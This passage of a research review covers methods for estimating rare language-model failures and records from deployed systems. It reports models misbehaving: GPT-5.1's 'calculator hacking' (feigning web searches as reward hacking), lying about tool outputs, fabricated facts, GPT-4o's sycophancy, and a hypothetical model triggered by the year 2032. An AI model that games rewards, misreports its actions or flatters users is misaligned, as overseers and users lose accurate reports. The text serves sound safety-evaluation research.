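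A test's contents depend on which model writes it. When Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral ones. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Combining questions from several models could balance these differences, but it would not have filled a gap they all shared. None of them wrote many questions about culture, even when given example questions or access to web search.

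The judge model can also be less reliable on some conversations. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, the best of the models tested. Its few large disagreements with people involved borderline cases and highly technical conversations. The technical disagreements are a concern because rare content is often technical. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that models' ratings of open-ended replies matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two good replies was better.

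If the same model writes the scenarios, judges the replies and is itself being tested, it may fail on a subject, never write a scenario about it, and not recognise the failure when it occurs. Using models from different companies reduces this risk, but the similar replies in *Artificial Hivemind* and the missing cultural questions suggest that some risk remains. Documents from specialists, frequency counts and records of real conversations can add subjects that none of the models would have suggested.

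## Statistical estimates of failures too rare for a test set

Even a well-chosen test of 1,000 items will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Running millions of tests is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often such failures occur from far fewer tests. Some methods measure how close each test came to a failure and extrapolate. Others make failures more common during testing, then adjust the estimate to account for the increase. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage, and most of the evidence comes from small models or narrowly defined failures.

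### Elicitation probability

A model samples its replies, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that asking it once produces a specified behaviour. Suppose that 100 test queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 for one model and one in a billion for another. If a tester asks each query once, the first model has a 90% chance of showing no failures, and the second is almost certain to show none. Over a million similar queries, the first model would fail about 1,000 times and the second would probably not fail at all.

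A tester can measure an elicitation probability by asking the same query many times and counting the failures. The tester can also pick one specific reply that would count as a failure and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. This second method takes less compute because it requires no sampling, but it leaves out every other wording of the same content. Jones and colleagues used it for most of their forecasts.

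### Forecasting the worst query

A service that receives 100,000 queries will probably meet one that is riskier than anything in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probability of that worst query as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of their rank. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest for the top 1 in 100.
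4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the top 1 in 100,000, or to whatever number of queries the service expects.

If the scores lie on a straight line, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top 1 in 1,000 has one of 0.001. Between them, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a quarter. Taking off another quarter at each step gives the forecast:

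| Query | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.006 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |

The double logarithm always keeps the forecast probability below 1. Multiplying the probability by ten at every step would fit the two measured points equally well, but it would give 0.1 for the top 1 in 100,000 and an impossible 10 for the top 1 in ten million.

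The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large number of independent draws approximately follows one of three curves. If that curve is the one called the Gumbel distribution, the share of queries with a score above some high value x is about

e^(−(x − μ)/β)

where μ and β are constants that set the curve's position and spread. The logarithm of this share is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues do not prove that elicitation scores behave this way. They argue for it by analogy with the regular improvement of language models as training grows, and then check whether the forecasts work.

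The main check used 100,000 model-written queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

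The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to about 1.3 with 1,000. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to each of them. In the example above, measuring 0.002 instead of 0.001 for the top 1 in 1,000 would nearly triple the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000, from 0.02 to 0.06.

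A service can also be risky when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.00005, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and forecast it from the same line. Their forecasts from tests of 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

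They also tried the more realistic measure, sampling 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a keyword. Forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has raised that probability above one half. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

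The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. That was true in these experiments because one generator wrote both. The results therefore show how well the method extrapolates from a few queries to many, but not how well it works when users or attackers change what they ask. The source of the queries matters. When Jones and colleagues compared attack queries written by two Claude models, the highest elicitation probability rose faster with the number of queries for one model's queries than for the other's. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight line may reflect variation among the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's replies. If so, a developer cannot reuse a line fitted to one set of queries for another.

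### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the queries fixed and studied how the replies varied. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark that used no tricks to get round the models' safety training. They first recorded each model's most likely reply, as many safety tests do, and then sampled 10,000 replies to every request. An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful.

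| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe with one sample per request. With a moderate number of samples, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. A developer's choice between the two models could therefore depend on how many samples the test used.

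With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. This is less of a concern for OLMo 3. Its figure is 17.9%, so even if every flagged reply were harmless, the judge's false alarm rate on its replies would be only about 2 in 100,000. The judge could still make more mistakes on other models' replies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

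### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is too expensive for routine use. Importance sampling, which Kim and colleagues applied to arithmetic problems, reduces the cost by drawing samples where failures are common and then reweighting them. Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more readily. The estimated elicitation probability is

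(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of sampled replies, h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving that reply, and q(xᵢ) is the altered model's.

Suppose that only two possible replies, A and B, are harmful. The original model gives A with probability 0.00008 and B with probability 0.00002, so the true elicitation probability is 0.0001. If a tester samples 500 replies from the original model, there is a 95% chance that none will be harmful. Suppose an altered model gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. About 250 of its 500 replies will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0002, because the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give either reply. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability.

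On real models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to leading but harmless questions, and it saved more samples when the behaviour was rarer. Their reference figures came from 10,000 direct samples, in which a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears once on average. The comparison therefore cannot confirm the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces.

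Even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the request in general. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner.

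They then accurately predicted the worst case among 70% of the reworded requests from estimates for the other 30%. The test was fairly easy, however. They split the data at random, so if they assigned each rewording separately, nearly every request had versions in both parts.

### When the weights mislead

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the altered model gives harmful reply B half the time and harmful reply A only once in 10,000, although A is four times as likely as B in the original model. A test of 500 samples from the altered model then has a 95% chance of missing A. If it does, the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate of 0.0001, and the tester sees about 250 harmful replies and a stable average, with no sign of the error. If A appears once, its weight of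 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.0016, 16 times the true rate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that long replies make this worse, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If one model's probability is 10% higher than the other's for every token, the ratio after 200 tokens is about 190 million. The paper's method adjusts the altered model step by step while checking whether a few large weights are starting to dominate, and it doesn't need examples of the failure to begin.

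They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the altered model. On GPT-2, 95% of its estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Those events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in the output. The sampling needed to check the estimates limited the tests to models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

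An alternative is to sample only from the original model but spend more effort on replies that seem likely to fail. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of replies at intervals and use the model's internal activity to group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose there are 100 half-written replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem likely to fail. The program copies those two until there are 50 and thins the other 98 to 50. The 50 copies share the original two replies' combined weight of 0.02, so each counts for 0.0004. If five of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Bad guesses about which replies are likely to fail make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

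Pernice and Aranguri use a method that needs no importance weights. They measure how often a model complies with harmful requests in a series of versions between a less safe variant and the original, and extrapolate the trend to the original. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale in their data, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. On Qwen3 4B, the method identified which apparently safe prompts would eventually produce a harmful reply, using up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. It also outperformed importance sampling, but they implemented importance sampling with a single altered model, whereas Angell and colleagues searched for one that gave stable weights.

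### Rare inputs and the model's internals

A failure can also be rare because the input that causes it is rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) always took the model's most likely next token, so that its output depended only on the input. They then estimated how often a random input would make the model produce a particular token. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight precisely defined distributions. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion random inputs from each distribution to get true probabilities to compare their estimates with. They focused on tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

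The paper compares two approaches. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target token. The second extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In the main version of the second approach, a program records the activations for, for example, 1,000 ordinary inputs and splits each set into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which gives a million artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the token. This can give an estimate even if none of the 1,000 real inputs produces the token.

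Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the ranking depends on how error is measured. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and estimated zero. The method based on activations never estimated zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

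A third method, which Parulekar and Liu designed, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit, the older method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) argues that methods that examine a model's internals are nevertheless more promising in the long run. Its example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A search works only if it can produce an input that triggers the failure. If a model misbehaved only on seeing one 20-digit number, few searches would find the number, but someone who could read the rule from the model's internals could calculate the probability of failure without knowing an input that triggers it. Success on models with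 four layers is weak evidence that anyone could do this for a large model.

### A chain of likelier events

RareTrap works without any access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, designed it for failures that come in degrees, such as replies that run on far too long. It expresses the probability of an extreme failure as a product:

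P(extreme) = P(mild) × P(serious, given mild) × P(extreme, given serious)

Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest number of prompts. For example, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 writes at least 20,000 tokens:

1. They gave the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 637 tokens.
2. Starting from the prompts behind those replies, they made small random changes and kept a changed prompt only if its reply still reached 637 tokens. After 900 more attempts, the longest tenth of the new set had at least 1,267 tokens.
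3. They repeated the process from those prompts. This time, 93% of the replies reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093, from 2,800 prompts. Direct sampling with as many prompts would have found about 26 such replies, so the chain gains little at this level. It becomes worthwhile for rarer events, because each further tenfold drop in probability adds 900 prompts to the chain but multiplies the number needed for direct sampling by ten.

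RareTrap uses only prompts and replies, so it also works on commercial models. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting and about 1 in 76 for GPT-5.4 at its highest setting. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest cases, its hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

Eshra and colleagues warn that these estimates are not failure rates in real use. To calculate a probability over prompts, they needed a distribution they could define exactly and sample from in small steps, so they generated random numbers and converted them into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a separate model, often a small one. Real users do not write prompts this way, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude.

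The result also depends on which model supplies the vocabulary. With Nemotron Nano's own vocabulary, the probability of an overlong reply was 54.5% instead of 0.93%. Both figures are valid, but they apply to different sets of prompts. Several models can still be compared if the same set is used for all of them. On one such set, Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts tried, while Qwen3 14B's estimated probability of reaching that length was about 0.4%.

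Eshra and colleagues found that RareTrap's estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where they compared the two. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, and they note that ties, such as several replies of the same length, can bias the result.

### What a proof can guarantee

All of these estimates can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on a prompt's true elicitation probability. The method treats the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. A program explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When it reaches a harmful one, it multiplies the token probabilities along the path and adds the result to a running total. If it finds two separate harmful openings with probabilities of 3 in ten million and 1 in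 ten million, the true probability is at least 4 in ten million, whatever the unexplored branches contain.

A poor search makes this lower bound less useful but never false. The guarantee does rest on several assumptions:

- **The checker defines harm.** In three of the experiments, the checker flagged any reply that contained one of three listed words, even if it was part of a warning. The proof concerns the checker's verdicts.
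- **Harm is permanent.** Once the checker has flagged the beginning of a reply, every continuation counts as harmful, including one that retracts what came before.
- **The settings are fixed.** The bound applies to one prompt, a maximum length and a particular way of sampling. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the bound from about 4 in ten million to about 4 in ten billion billion.

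The program also needs the model's token probabilities, as well as its activations to guide the search.

A lower bound can only show that a model fails too often. To show that a model is safe, Nazeri and colleagues need an upper bound, which they calculate with the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact version of the calculation behind the rule of three. The upper bound holds only with a chosen level of confidence. For the same prompt at a temperature of 1.0, it was 5.2% with 95% confidence, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. Much of that gap exists because the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about 70 replies, but bringing the upper bound down to the lower one would take nearly nine million replies without a failure.

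### What each probability refers to

The methods give probabilities of different things, so their results are not interchangeable:

| Method | What is random | Access needed | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Queries, and in some measures replies | Token probabilities, or many replies per query | The source of the test queries, assumed to match use |
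| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Replies | Model weights | One fixed query at a time |
| Estimates from activations (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Model internals | Precisely defined artificial inputs |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Mainly prompts | Replies only | Token strings made from random numbers |
| Guaranteed lower bound (Nazeri and colleagues) | Replies | Token probabilities and activations | One fixed prompt |

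The failure rate in use is the average elicitation probability over the queries that people send. An estimate for one fixed query is only one term in that average, and an estimate over artificial prompts may leave out most of the queries that matter. Deployment simulation, which replays past conversations to a new model, uses a more realistic distribution of queries, though Eshra and colleagues note that its estimates become less precise as failures become rarer.

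Every method in the table also needs someone to specify the failure beforehand, as a target reply, a keyword, a judge's instructions or a measure such as length. In the importance-sampling formula, h(x) is 0 for any reply the judge isn't instructed to flag, however harmful, so an unforeseen kind of failure adds nothing to the estimate. The methods can find surprising routes to a predefined failure, as RareTrap did with GPT-5.4's empty replies, but they cannot identify new kinds of failure.

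If someone later notices a new kind of failure, researchers may be able to rescore the stored replies. Liu and colleagues show that their samples still give an unbiased estimate when the definition of failure changes, because they all come from the original model. Samples from a model altered to produce one kind of failure may contain hardly any examples of another.

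## What deployed systems show about rare failures

A statistical estimate of how often a rare failure occurs requires a definition of the failure and a set of queries. A company that runs a popular chatbot has better queries than any test author, because it can log what people ask. It can also search the replies for kinds of failure that nobody had defined. Companies have used their logs to forecast how an unreleased model will behave and to trace failures that their tests missed.

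### Replaying old conversations to a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested deployment simulation on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
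2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

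The four releases supplied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, extremism and encouraging delusions. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as claiming to have finished a task or misstating what a software tool returned.

None of the 20 categories covers ordinary factual mistakes. A reply falls under "fabricated facts" only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is false. The results are evidence about rare failures, but they do not show whether rare inputs cause more of them, because the researchers did not sort the conversations by how unusual they were.

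The sample includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. People may well choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and attached files can contain unusual material. The rates in the excluded conversations could be higher or lower.

Replays also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of items from ordinary test sets.

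### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two simpler forecasts. The first uses OpenAI's existing tests of new models on a selection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. The other forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

The nine categories and three model changes give 27 cases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

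Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so the test could not detect a change, although the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without extremism, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven of ten. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed less, the replays were right in eight and the difficult prompts in nine, which is little better than guessing.

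The replays also produced forecasts of the rates themselves. Across all 20 categories and three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7.

The correlation is weaker evidence of the replays' accuracy than it looks. Some categories are about a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

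A stricter test gave a similar result. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that replays would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. The replays did better in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives most weight to large errors in common categories, and a few of those decided the outcome. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

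| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays' success on lying about tools almost exactly offset their error on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining shortfall came from calculator hacking.

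Williams and colleagues point out that the replays beat a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the nine categories that changed less, the replays beat it in only three. The first result is encouraging, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed, and a developer cannot identify those categories before release.

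Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. They revised them in April, after improving the replay software but before looking at the real rates. After looking, they corrected a copying mistake that had made the replays look better against the previous rates, and another error that had weakened the forecasts based on difficult prompts. After both corrections, the replays beat the forecasts based on difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They do not treat this result as confirmation because they made the corrections late.

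The "real" rates also depend on the grader. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50,000 as extremist. That adds 2 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the real rate, so the two still agree, but nearly half of the 4.6 per 100,000 recorded for GPT-5.4 would be false alarms. Failures that the grader overlooks are likewise missing from both rates. Several categories also rely on the model's written reasoning to show what it is doing, so if a future model wrote down less of its reasoning, its measured rate could fall without any improvement in its behaviour.

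### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classifies it as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers knew of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations with these models.

Developers missed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 because they had no test for it. An ordinary arithmetic test would probably not have revealed it, because a correct sum earns full marks however the model got there. The failure was also too common to blame on a small sample, since OpenAI reports that it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in these releases.

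A replay does not require such a test. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 old conversations with GPT-5 and ran the automated audit on its replies, the audit found calculator hacking. The old conversations only needed to contain the kinds of request that led GPT-5.1 to do this. If OpenAI had run this audit before release, it would have known about the problem in time.

The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and they call the result limited evidence of what an audit can find. The result also covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common. An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misbehaviour, so the researchers could not use that release to test the audit again.

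Once calculator hacking was on the list, the replays forecast its rate poorly. They predicted a fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, which would have led a developer who relied on them to conclude that the problem was nearly solved. The rate roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Why the replays went wrong

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment or chance. They isolated the effect of the different conversations by comparing this replay with the earlier one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations.

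Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If it had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the live service. They say they have since fixed this, but further forecasts are needed to confirm that the fix works.

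The small effect of the conversations supports the method, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and a new tool or ability could change what people ask far more. Even under a single model, misbehaviour rates drifted from week to week, and in the median category they varied more while one model was in use than between adjacent models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so the drift may not all come from users. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

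Tools are harder to reproduce because an agent that writes software may make hundreds of calls to other programs, whose outputs depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' outputs, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

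To check the result, they showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all the extra help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With all that help, the simulation is realistic enough that a language model can't reliably tell it from a real session, but a difference the model doesn't detect could still change how often a new model misbehaves.

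### Replays without private logs

Outsiders cannot replay ChatGPT's recent conversations, because OpenAI keeps them private. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public log from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these answers differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

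Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for spotting large differences, but too unreliable for choosing between similar models. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error in the categories for deception and similar conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, an increase that could be due to chance.

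WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so its conversations may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies'. Anyone can run the replay, but only OpenAI could check these forecasts, because the real rates also come from its private logs.

### How rare a failure a replay can find

Replays draw from roughly the right distribution, but they are still samples and can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

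Finding a new kind of failure takes more examples than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their method would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the audit of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. On that assumption, finding nothing rules out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 71,000 times a day, and the audit could still miss it.

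Williams and colleagues suggest using a form of importance sampling to choose which conversations to replay. This would help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that depend on a tool or ability no earlier model had, because old conversations would not contain requests that use it.

### A failure that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions by Sunday 27 April, and it began restoring the previous version on Monday.

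According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's scores on the company's test sets generally looked good. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people, also seemed to like it. Some employees who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

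Rarity is an unlikely explanation, since the change was obvious within days and did not depend on unusual requests. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It recorded signs of approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, which flattery tends to win. Testing the update on a hundred times as many people would have measured its popularity more precisely without revealing the problem. OpenAI thinks an added training signal based on the same kind of feedback may have helped cause the sycophancy.

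OpenAI also wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier. A test drawn from older conversations might therefore have given too little weight to the requests where sycophancy does the most harm. OpenAI did not say how many replies were sycophantic, so the case gives no failure rate.

### Bugs that tests did not reproduce

Anthropic has published rates for some failures in its own service, although faulty software around the models caused them. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the replies worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the error affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong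 type of server.

A low error rate per request can affect a large share of users because each person sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of being affected. In practice the rate varied, and follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some people got many bad replies and others got none.

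An error in 0.8% of requests is common enough to occur during an ordinary test, but may be too rare to detect from the score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 items right. If the error affects 0.8% of requests and all of those fail, the expected score drops by 0.64 percentage points, about half of the score's standard error of 1.3 points. The real effect would have been smaller because, as Anthropic notes, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and said it would run tests continuously on the live service.

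A later bug depended on an uncommon situation. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic made a change to Claude Code that was meant to drop the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session left idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software dropped older reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff.

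The tests missed the bug mainly because their distribution differed from that of real use. There is little reason to include an hour-long pause in an automated test, but users take breaks that long, for example at lunch. A thousand more tests without a long pause would not have found the bug. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and many employees were using a different version from the public.

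The same account describes a gap in test coverage. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its messages short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When users complained that quality had fallen, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic credits users with helping it find and fix these problems. Complaints about the routing error began in early August 2025, but at first they looked like the usual variation in feedback, so the company did not open an investigation until late that month. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback.

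Most of the people who reported these bugs could see that something was wrong. Code fails to run, or Thai characters appear in an English reply, as happened with another bug that August. Someone who asks about the history of an obscure village may be unable to tell that the answer is false, and people seldom complain about a reply that flatters them. Failures on rare facts are therefore probably underrepresented in user reports, although nobody can measure the gap from the reports alone.

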